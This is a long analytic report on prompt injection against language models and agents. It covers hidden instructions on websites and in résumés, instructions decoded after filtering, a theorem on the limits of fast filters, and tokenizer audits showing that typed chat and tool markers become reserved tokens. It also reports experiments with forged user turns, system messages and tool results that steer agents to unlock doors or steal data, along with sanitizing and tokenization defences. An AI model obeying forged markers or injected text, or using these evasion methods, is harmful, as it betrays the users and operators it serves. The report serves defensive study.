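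Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, another 2026 report from Forcepoint, examines ten live websites. Four had the instruction in an HTML comment, four hid it with styling, one put it in the page's metadata, and one displayed it openly. One of the styled examples used a class normally used for screen-reader text, so a filter couldn't safely treat that class as proof of an attack.

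The instructions' aims ranged from taking a $5,000 payment to making the assistant write a poem about corn. The pages show that people published the instructions, but not that any agent obeyed them, so Sewani goes too far in presenting them as proof that attackers have turned prompt injection into an attack that works.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques found on live web pages. It describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer, though the company had not confirmed a case in which such an attack fooled a reviewing system in use. The report begins with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it quotes. A filter that flagged all text addressed to an AI would flag this request too.

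### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

David C's example of a candidate who hides a line in a résumé is realistic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them for prompt injection. The rate was 1.19% in a set from July 2024 to November 2025 and 0.91% in another that went back to 2019.

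Their main detector works on the PDF before its styling is lost. It uses simple rules to flag tiny letters, text that nearly matches its background, and passages that leave almost no ink on the rendered page. A language model then classifies only the flagged passages as deliberately hidden or not. This step is needed because decorative text and leftovers from file conversion can also be invisible. The researchers also built a slower detector, which uses a model to compare the rendered pages with the extracted text and find text that doesn't appear on the pages.

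| | Rules, then a model | Drawn page against extracted text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Share of flagged résumés that were real cases | 86.1% | 92.7% |

The slower detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden and often timed out on very long résumés. Zhang and colleagues used the faster one for the full count.

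The researchers call the result of about 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't fully support that. On the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed, the faster one flagged 793, of which about 683 were real. The slower one found 41 real cases that the faster one had missed. That makes about 724 known cases, fewer than the 793 flagged, so the raw count was too high. The true number could still be larger, because both detectors may have missed some. The researchers checked 100 of the résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if 2% of those résumés had it.

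More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Their hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or passages copied from job advertisements, meant to score well in keyword matching. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before screening with language models was common. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection, but most of it isn't if the term means text that a model takes for an instruction. The paper's percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or roughly 1 in 1,400, contained explicit instructions.

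Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a press article about the study, blurs this distinction by saying that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions and that the trend is accelerating quickly. In the longer dataset, the share of flagged résumés rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The estimated number of flagged résumés on one hireEZ product kept growing because total applications grew faster than the rate fell.

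The study also shows how much less a filter can detect when it receives only extracted text. On a test set with 100 confirmed cases among 10,000 résumés, two general-purpose detectors of prompt injection found 5 and 7 of them. A third found 87 but also flagged nearly every harmless résumé. The test favoured the researchers' own methods, since it included only cases that both of their detectors had already caught. Even so, the general-purpose detectors seem to have done poorly mainly because extracted text doesn't show what was hidden. A list of programming languages is normal in a résumé and is suspicious only if someone hid it.

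Hidden instructions don't necessarily work on the model that reads them. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers containing hidden instructions. Most of the frontier models hardly changed their grades, but Gemini 3 Pro did when long injections appeared near the start or middle of longer papers. Older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, were easy to influence. For a recruiter with a recent model, the fake skills may therefore be a greater risk than the commands, because the model is supposed to take skills into account.

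### When the decoding happens after the check

A model may act on text that its input filter never checked, because other software can change or add text after the filter runs. A browser may run a script that adds words to a page. An agent may read the writing in an image. A model with a Python tool may decode a row of seemingly meaningless symbols into a sentence.

A filter can catch some encoded instructions by decoding the text before checking it, as OpenRouter's does with tag characters, Base64 and hexadecimal. But it can try only the methods on its list, and each additional method takes time and makes it more likely that harmless data will decode to a forbidden word. The model may still decode text using a method the filter's developers didn't consider, or using rules given elsewhere in the prompt.

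Checking the text again after each step helps when the decoded version appears in text the filter scans. If an agent decodes a message with a Python tool, the result normally comes back as a tool message, whose text OpenRouter scans by default. Filters that clean tool results also process it. But the hidden instruction in Graves's plain version was only to give a particular one-word answer, and it matches none of OpenRouter's patterns even after decoding. If the model decodes the message in its own reasoning, there is no tool result to check.

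### A theorem about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no sufficiently fast input filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. A harmful prompt here is one that leads the model to produce dangerous output, whether or not it involves prompt injection.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The filter has to run much faster than the model. Its developers may try out prompts on the model while building the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's internal workings. It also has to let innocent prompts through, since a filter that blocked everything would be trivially safe. Those prompts have to vary enough for an attacker to hide a message in their wording. Time-lock puzzles, a type of cryptographic puzzle, also have to be secure.

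A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The version in the proof starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and a starting number r. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known way to find s is to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in a row.

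With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings leave remainders of 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The solution is then 2^4 = 16, which takes only two squarings. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for anyone to work out from n, and t is large enough to make repeated squaring slow.

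In the proof, the attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker needs a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing at random among plausible next words. The program uses those digits to make its choices, so the finished prompt reads like any other, but its exact wording encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request.

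The model in the proof recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On ordinary prompts, it nearly always behaves like the normal model it was built from. A fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can barely do better than guessing which prompts carry a message. In the formal version, the model needs time roughly proportional to t for each token, and the result covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1.

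Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, including ones slower than the model, as long as they can't break standard encryption. Both theorems assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that attackers can use, so it effectively helps them. Another result covers sanitizers that rewrite prompts, but only if a watermark hidden in the text would survive their edits.

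All of these results show only that such a model exists. No ordinary chatbot is known to reconstruct the random choices behind a prompt and then square a number millions of times. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that cryptographic flaws that looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair reason not to promise that a filter will protect every possible model, but it gives little evidence of how well filters work on the models people use now.

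The theorem also does not limit how many ordinary attacks a filter can catch. A fast program can decode a tag character with one subtraction and find white text on a white page by comparing two colours. Everyday paraphrases do get past pattern filters, but not because the filters lack time to solve a puzzle.

The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that are as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such filters make little sense, since a developer who trusted one could use it in place of the model, and a developer who didn't would have to make it safe first. The argument is weaker for prompt injection. A recruiter could run two copies of the same model, one that only checks CVs for hidden instructions and one that can send email. An applicant who fooled the checker would still have to fool the second copy to get an email sent.

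## Forged reasoning and tool markers in 256 tokenizers

Forged markers should be easier to stop than paraphrased or hidden instructions, because the tokenizer's files list the strings it turns into reserved identifiers. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published an audit of tokenizers from popular open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every tokenizer they tested turned markers typed into a message into reserved identifiers, and the usual remedy prevented this in fewer than half of them.

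### How the audit worked

The researchers started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running code supplied with the model, which left 256. To find each model's control tokens, they ran sample conversations through its template and recorded the reserved identifiers that appeared in the output.

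They then put each marker into a user message and checked whether the tokenizer produced a reserved identifier. They tried the marker alone, inside a sentence, with padding, repeated, between line breaks and in several Unicode forms. A tokenizer counted as forgeable if any of these produced the identifier. All 256 were forgeable through the plain encoding function. Willison had hoped that the function that applies the chat template would be safe, but 99.6% of the tokenizers were forgeable through it too.

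Finally, they repeated the tests with `split_special_tokens` switched on, which is supposed to make the tokenizer treat typed markers as ordinary text. Markers could still be forged in 145 of the 256 tokenizers (56.6%).

| Company | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
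| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The overall figure depends partly on which models are popular, since Qwen alone supplied almost a quarter of the sample. But when Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, counted each distinct tokenizer configuration once, they still found the gap in about half of them.

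### Why the option misses think tags

In August 2023, Hugging Face added a `split_special_tokens` option to Transformers, a library many developers use to run open models. The option is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*.

A tokenizer keeps a table of the tokens its developers added to the basic vocabulary, and each entry has a flag that marks whether it is special. The option affects only entries flagged as special. In 56.2% of the tokenizers, at least one control token is not flagged, which accounts for all but one of the 145 tokenizers that remained forgeable. The tags around reasoning, tool calls and tool results got through most often.

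In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*, a user posted a typical table from a Qwen-style tokenizer. Fourteen of its 26 entries are declared special, including the markers that open and close a message. The other twelve are the pairs of tags for reasoning, tool calls and tool results, plus six markers for completing code. With the option on, this tokenizer would convert a typed message boundary into ordinary text but would still convert a typed think tag into reserved identifier 151667.

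Developers may have a good reason not to declare these tags special, so the gap is unlikely to be mere carelessness. Hugging Face's software can drop special tokens when it converts a model's output to text, and a reply in the forum thread suggests that developers leave some markers undeclared to keep them visible there. A program that separates reasoning from the answer, or looks for tool calls, may need to find the tags in that text. Because one flag affects both input and output, declaring the think tags special to protect the input might break such a program.

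The option is also awkward to use because it applies to all the text in a tokenizer call. If an application has already joined the template and the messages into one string, the option will split the template's genuine markers too, so the developer has to encode the messages separately.

### Deleting, masking and escaping markers

A sanitizer can remove the markers before the tokenizer runs, using the list in the tokenizer's files. It can remove markers whether or not they are declared special, including the think and tool tags that the option misses.

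*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind for applications that apply a fixed instruction to outside text, such as rating a résumé. The application supplies the instruction and the text separately, and StruQ joins them with reserved tokens that separate the parts (delimiters). Before joining them, it deletes any copies of those delimiters from the outside text. Deleting one delimiter can join the characters on either side into another, so the filter repeats the deletion until a pass changes nothing.

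StruQ also deletes pairs of hash marks, because Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could use them as a fake delimiter with some success. This can remove subheading marks from harmless documents written in Markdown, a common plain-text format that uses two hash marks for a subheading.

Yang and colleagues also tested masking, which leaves a placeholder, and escaping, which they did with full-width characters. Attackers use similar look-alikes to hide words from pattern filters, but here the defender uses them to keep a program from recognizing a marker.

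### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose changing the tokenizer instead of the message. They call their three-step method nameless tokenization because the control tokens keep their reserved identifiers but lose the strings that would let anyone type them.

1. **Make a second encoder for text.** A tokenizer normally looks for added tokens in its table before it splits the remaining text into ordinary tokens. The operator makes a copy of the tokenizer, empties that table, and turns off the step that adds markers for the start or end of a text. The copy still splits ordinary words as before, but it no longer has a table entry that turns a typed marker into a reserved identifier.
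2. **Find the genuine markers.** The software fills in the chat template with a placeholder for each message. Any marker in the result must have come from the template, because no message text is there yet. The software cuts the result at these markers and writes their reserved identifiers directly.
3. **Encode everything else.** The software puts the messages back and passes the text between the genuine markers to the second encoder. It keeps neighbouring template text and message text together, so that words at the edge of a message split in the same way as before.

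The second encoder, E_c, has to meet the condition from the start of the report, that no typed text produces a reserved identifier from the template's set C:

E_c(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

The second encoder cannot produce those identifiers from any string, so an operator doesn't have to guess which strings attackers will try. This holds only if the emptied table was the only way to produce them. Kimi-K2, for example, keeps its five tool markers in the basic vocabulary, so Zhan and colleagues had to restrict the encoder further for that model.

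Mistral AI had already described the same principle. In its older format, the markers around a user's instruction were ordinary text that took up about three tokens each and that any user could type. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, later versions insert the identifiers directly, and the marker strings exist only to help people discuss the identifiers. Yet in Yang and colleagues' experiments, standard tokenization for Ministral-3-8B still turned typed markers into reserved identifiers, so the principle protects a model only if the software that runs it also follows the principle.

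Nameless tokenization covers only text, so if a service lets callers send token numbers, they can send the reserved ones. The method would also turn genuine think tags into ordinary text if an application stores the model's earlier replies as plain text with the tags included, because it encodes all message text the same way. The application should instead store the reasoning in its own field and let the template add the tags.

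### 16,415 altered markers

To test the guarantee, the researchers generated 16,415 altered markers by changing capitals, inserting spaces or zero-width characters, and converting them to other Unicode forms. Without a defence, 27.3% of these put a reserved identifier into the model's input. With `split_special_tokens`, the rate was 5.1% overall and 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. The rate was zero with nameless tokenization and with filters that searched for the markers.

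Some alterations probably left the marker intact, so the 27.3% doesn't mean that tokenizers recognize a quarter of misspelled markers. Unicode normalization, for instance, doesn't change plain English letters and punctuation, so a marker made of those comes out the same. This would also explain why a simple search did so well, since it looks for the same strings as the tokenizer. On this test, nameless tokenization and a complete search list protect equally well, but they differ in what happens to the text.

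### When somebody needs to ask about a marker

Suppose a developer who runs a Qwen model pastes in the end of a chat template, containing an opening and a closing think tag, and asks whether the tags are switching off the model's reasoning. Without a defence, the tokenizer turns both tags into reserved identifiers, and the model receives a reasoning block in the middle of the question. `split_special_tokens` would not prevent this, because Qwen's think tags are not declared special. If the model then quotes the closing tag in its reply using the reserved identifier, Qwen's sample code will cut off the first part of the answer, because it treats everything before the last closing think tag as reasoning.

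Stripping deletes the tags, so the developer's question refers to text the model doesn't receive. Masking shows that the template contained two markers but may not show which ones. Escaping keeps the tags readable, but if the model copies the full-width versions into a corrected template, that template won't work. With nameless tokenization, the model receives the tags exactly as the developer typed them, as ordinary text. The model could still output a reserved identifier, since the method changes only the input.

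Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 questions about blocks of text that contained a model's own markers. One block imitated a server log containing a saved conversation. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with "REDACTED". The results are averages over five models.

| Method | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Average |
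|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Strip | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

The undefended models did badly because a model that copies a marker may output the identifier that ends its reply. Nameless tokenization did much better on copying and naming, which depend on the marker's exact text. Masking and escaping did slightly better on redaction. This is unsurprising for masking, because the sanitizer has already replaced the markers and the model only has to change the placeholders.

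Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions show what sanitizers destroy, but not how often the loss matters. A shop's chatbot could probably strip every marker without customers noticing, but doing so would be a poor choice for a coding assistant whose users build software around language models.

Nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method for every attack-free prompt. Its average accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the standard method. The difference came from one model, gpt-oss-20b, whose answers varied between runs.

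### What attackers gain from a real marker

The researchers then tested whether these methods stop attacks on the same five models: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b. On each of 296 items, the models had to judge the sentiment of a text, decide whether one statement followed from another, or answer a question about a passage. The researchers added to each item an instruction to print a fixed string, and an attack succeeded if the string appeared in the output.

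All five versions of the prompt contained the same instruction. The first had no markers, and the second put misspelled markers before the instruction. The third forged a user turn by closing the user's message, adding a short reply as if from the assistant, and opening a new user message containing the instruction. The fourth put the instruction in a forged system message, and the fifth put it in a forged tool result. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the models, except that the last row covers only Ministral and Qwen because the others have no tool role.

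| Attack | No defence | Strip | Mask | Escape | Nameless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain instruction | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

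Nameless tokenization hardly weakened the forged user turn. The markers' appearance raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, from 62.4% to 92.8%, while their reserved identifiers added only another 7.1 points. Under nameless tokenization, misspelled markers worked as well as real ones. The models evidently respond to text that looks like the start of a new turn, whatever token identifiers encode it. Stripping and masking did better here because they also make the text look less like a new turn.

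Almost all of the 7.1-point drop came from Ministral, where success fell from 100% to 67.2%. On the other four models, success changed by 2 points or less. When Yang and colleagues tried a differently worded instruction that asked for a verification code, removing the identifiers raised average success from 90.8% to 92.0%.

The method did worse against forged system messages, whose average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. On Llama it rose from 25.7% to 90.9%, while on Qwen it fell from 100% to 71.3%. When the markers are real, the instruction sits in a separate system message, followed by the opening of a new user message, and some models mostly ignored it there. Without the reserved identifiers, all of this text stays inside the user's current message, which the model is about to answer. The three sanitizers also raised the average, so the increase isn't specific to nameless tokenization.

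The strongest evidence for the method comes from forged tool results, whose average success rate fell from 33.1% to 7.4%. Ministral never followed the forged result when its markers were real, so the whole improvement came from Qwen, where success dropped from 66.2% to 14.5%. Strangely, masking raised success on Ministral from zero to 76.7%.

The audit shows that typed think tags often reach a model as real ones, but none of the five attacks forged a reasoning block, so the experiments don't show how much an attacker would gain from doing so. The plain instruction also worked so often that the percentages are a poor guide to the danger in a well-protected application. Yang and colleagues present these percentages as a way to separate the effects of appearance and identifiers, not as an estimate of risk.

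### One warning in the system message

The researchers repeated the attacks with a short warning in the system message that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | Plain instruction, no warning | Plain instruction, with warning | Forged user turn, with warning | Forged user turn, with warning and nameless tokenization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
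| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% |

The warning alone stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma but had no useful effect on gpt-oss. With the warning, Llama and Ministral almost always ignored the plain instruction but still obeyed nearly every forged user turn. Removing the reserved identifiers cut the success rate of those forged turns to 50.0% on Llama and 23.3% on Ministral. On Qwen, it cut the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%.

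These results support Yang and colleagues' view that their method helps least when nothing else defends the prompt, but they don't show that it is the best way to stop forged turns. Stripping cut the success rate to 0.7% on Ministral, and masking cut it to 23.6% on Llama. Averaged over all five models with the warning in place, forged user turns succeeded 43.4% of the time with nameless tokenization, 42.5% with stripping and 37.7% with masking, compared with 69.9% without any of them.

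Yang and colleagues recommend nameless tokenization as the default because they say it closes the channel without drawbacks. That claim is too strong, given the results with forged system messages, but nameless tokenization is a good default for an agent that reads tool results or an assistant whose users discuss markers. An operator should test it on the model in use, with the application's actual system message.

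### Training a model to ignore imitation markers

Since much of the attack's strength comes from its appearance, a defender can train the model not to respond to that appearance, which is the other half of StruQ. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on ordinary examples mixed with examples that had an extra instruction in the outside text. In some of these, the instruction followed a fake reply and made-up delimiters. They always trained the models to ignore the extra instruction.

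Before this training, an attack with a fake reply and real delimiters succeeded 96% of the time on both models. With the training and the filter, it never succeeded. The researchers also tried slightly altered delimiters, such as ones with a typo or different capitalization, which the filter doesn't catch. These worked in most attempts on the undefended models but at most 1% of the time after training.

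The reserved tokens seem to have contributed little to this. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary text for the delimiters but kept the same training and a strong filter, the best attack of this type succeeded only 1% of the time. The version with reserved tokens scored slightly better on answer quality, at 67.6% compared with 66.0%.

StruQ was much weaker against automated attacks that tailored the wording to each task. One such attack, which used the model's internal calculations, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. StruQ also requires someone to separate the instruction from the data. A developer can do this in a program that summarizes emails, but people using a chatbot are unlikely to label every part of what they type.

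Yang and colleagues compared their method with two newer training approaches, using three versions of one model. ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the model, stopped almost every attack without help from the tokenizer, but accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7% instead of 86.1%. Instructional segment embedding, which adds a signal to each token to show which part of the prompt it belongs to, kept accuracy at about 85%. Adding nameless tokenization to that version reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0%. It also raised the success rate of forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%, so two defences that each help on their own can evidently interfere with each other.

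### Does HTML escaping protect a prompt?

Developers who use a model through a company's API usually can't change the tokenizer or retrain the model. Some of their applications already escape text for a different reason. Handlebars is a program for filling in templates, originally for web pages, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses it by default for prompt templates. Handlebars rewrites characters with a special meaning in HTML, including angle brackets, when a field is in double braces, but inserts the text unchanged when the field is in triple braces.

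Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether this web protection also stops forged role markers and found that it depends on the characters in them. Escaping changed every marker in the ChatML, Llama 3 and XML formats, which rely on angle brackets, but none of the Markdown headings or "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels. In the Llama 2 format, two of the six types of marker survived because they use square brackets.

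Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, using 16 scenarios, six marker formats and a version without markers. The injected text asked the model either to abandon its task and print a code or to reveal a secret from its instructions. Escaping reduced the first request's success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini, and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The change on GPT-4.1 mini was too small to distinguish from chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied. Escaping made no statistically significant difference to how often any model revealed the secret.

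For GPT-4o mini, the effect of HTML escaping mostly depended on whether the markers contained characters that escaping changes. Escaping cut the success rate from 56% to 12% with Llama 3 markers but left it at 100% with "Human:" and "Assistant:". The same request without any markers succeeded 88% of the time, or 90% with escaping, so an attacker could do better against this model by leaving out the Llama 3 markers, whether or not the input is escaped.

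In these tests, the application sent the whole prompt as a single user message, and the markers reached the models as ordinary text. Rashidi therefore expects escaping to matter more on a server whose tokenizer converts typed markers into reserved identifiers, and calls the results a conservative lower bound on the risk of inserting raw text on such a server. This may be true of some models and attacks, but it is doubtful as a general rule, because Yang and colleagues found that forged system messages on Gemma, Llama and Ministral were less successful with reserved identifiers than without them.

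HTML escaping would also break Qwen's think and tool-call tags, which use angle brackets, although Rashidi didn't test them. This side effect gives developers who can't control the tokenizer a reason to leave escaping on. But escaping would also rewrite every less-than sign in a pasted program, so it would cause much the same problem for a coding assistant as a sanitizer does.

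## How much of an attack disappears when the marker loses its token

In Yang and colleagues' main test, removing the reserved identifiers reduced the success rate of forged user turns by only 7.1 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in September 2026, made the same change to markers forged inside tool results, and success fell by 39 to 66 points on three of their four main models. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, where the drop was 0.3 points in one and about 58 in the other.

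### Same text, different tokens

In Qwen3's format, the marker that opens a message is twelve characters long. A tokenizer can turn it into one reserved identifier or into six ordinary subwords, the word fragments that make up normal text. Both versions convert back to the same characters, so a log of the conversation looks the same either way. The server's software determines which version the model receives, even though the attacker chooses the characters. When Zhan and colleagues placed markers in user messages and tool results, vLLM, a common program for running open models, produced the reserved identifier.

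The researchers used this choice to separate the effect of a marker's identifier from the effect of its text. Their test cases come from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In 510 "direct harm" cases, the attacker instructs the agent to do something damaging, such as unlock the user's front door. In the other 544, the "data stealing" cases, the attacker instructs the agent to fetch private data and email it to them.

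Under InjecAgent's original rule, a data-stealing attack succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful once the model's next tool calls include the attacker's tool, so their data-stealing success rates include attacks in which the agent might never have emailed the data.

The forged text closes the tool result, opens a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and then opens a new user message. The researchers compared four versions of each prompt:

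- Reserved: the forged markers reach the model as reserved identifiers.
- Split: the same markers reach it as ordinary subwords.
- Matched: the markers keep their reserved identifiers, but ordinary words at the start of the tool result arrive in smaller pieces, so that the prompt has as many tokens as the Split version.
- Plaintext: the instruction has no markers, only role labels in plain words.

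The Matched version is necessary because splitting the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens, depending on the model, and the extra tokens might weaken the attack on their own. Models usually handle oddly divided words well. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) that this tolerance develops during instruction tuning, the training that turns a text-continuation model into an assistant. If the odd divisions do weaken the attack, they lower Matched's success rate and make the measured effect of the identifiers too small.

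The study covers only open-weight models whose operators control the tokenizer. It excludes hosted services that accept only text, because their customers cannot choose between the two encodings.

### Measuring the identity gap

Zhan and colleagues call the effect of the reserved identifiers the identity gap, written Δ:

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split),

where ASR is the attack success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 97.8% of cases in the Matched version and 39.7% in the Split version. Subtracting gives 58.1 points. The paper's figure is 58.2 because the researchers subtracted before rounding. Out of 400 cases, that is a fall from about 391 successes to about 159.

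Each case appears in both versions, so the gap Δ depends only on cases where the outcome differs. If b cases succeed only in the Matched version and c only in the Split version, then Δ = (b − c)/n for n cases. The researchers ran each test three to five times because 0.8% to 23.7% of individual outcomes changed between identical runs, even with random word choice turned off. They treated a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run.

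### Three large gaps and one small one

The table gives average success rates on 400 cases for each combination of model and attack type.

| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
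| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout, so the extra tokens explain almost none of the drop. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than plain words, so an attacker gained nothing by typing a marker once the server had removed its identifier.

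Zhan and colleagues tested whether splitting words right beside a marker disturbs the model more than splitting them at the start of the tool result. They moved the extra tokens to the text just before or just after the marker. The lowest gap on Llama was then 44.1 points, and the results for GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS hardly changed. The gaps on Llama and Seed-OSS were also nearly the same when the models ran on different software. This is good evidence that the identifiers themselves cause most of the drop on these three models.

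The evidence for the 8.1-point gap on Qwen3-8B is weaker. Two other samples of 400 direct-harm cases gave gaps of 4.9 and 6.9 points, neither of which was significant in every run. A test on all 510 cases gave a gap of 7.1 points, which was significant in every run. The gap on direct harm therefore seems real but small, and no gap was established on data stealing. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points on direct harm.

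On the models tested, an adaptive attacker recovered most of the lost attack success. Δ therefore measures how much a standard forged template depends on its identifiers, but it is not a reliable measure of how much protection an operator will get.

### Why Qwen3-8B hardly needs the identifier

Qwen3-8B evidently recognizes its own markers by their spelling. When the researchers capitalized the first letter of each split marker without changing the number of tokens, the attack's success rate fell by 39.1 points. The same change moved the rate by less than 10 points on every other model.

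Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the researchers suspected that it used this step to work out what the split markers meant. They ran the direct-harm cases with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else the same.

| | Reserved | Matched | Split | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning on | 84.3% | 83.5% | 74.7% | 8.8 |
| Reasoning off | 86.8% | 85.5% | 35.7% | 49.8 |

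Without reasoning, the attack still worked when the markers kept their identifiers, but its success rate in the Split version fell by more than half. Qwen3-8B called no tool on 64% of Split prompts, up from 25%. The Reserved and Matched rates did not fall, so the model could still call tools. The gap on data stealing rose from 0.4 to 26.2 points, and the direct-harm gap on Qwen3-32B rose from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

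Reasoning clearly helps Qwen3-8B act on forged markers that reach it as ordinary text. But the attack still worked in more than a third of direct-harm cases with reasoning off, so Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that an injection without reserved identifiers needs the model's reasoning to take effect is too broad.

These results also help explain why an earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect of splitting markers on Qwen3-8B. That study measured the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own cases, the probability on Qwen3-8B started above 99% in every case and barely moved, while on Llama it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. They had already written the opening of a tool call for the model to complete, so they measured which tool the model would choose, but not whether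 it would have called one at all.

The size of the gap also depends on how the marker is divided. Deng and colleagues split it into single characters, which the tokenizer would not normally do. When Zhan and colleagues did the same, the gap in attack success on Qwen3-8B was about 54 points, compared with 8 when they split the marker into the usual subwords.

### How a number comes to have authority

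A model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of values it learned during training. Zhan and colleagues think that instruction tuning gives the reserved markers' vectors their authority. In that training, reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries, so the model can learn to treat their vectors as a signal that a new message with new instructions has started. A forged marker that reaches the model with the same vector gives the same signal. If the marker is split into ordinary subwords, the model has to infer from the text that a new message has begun.

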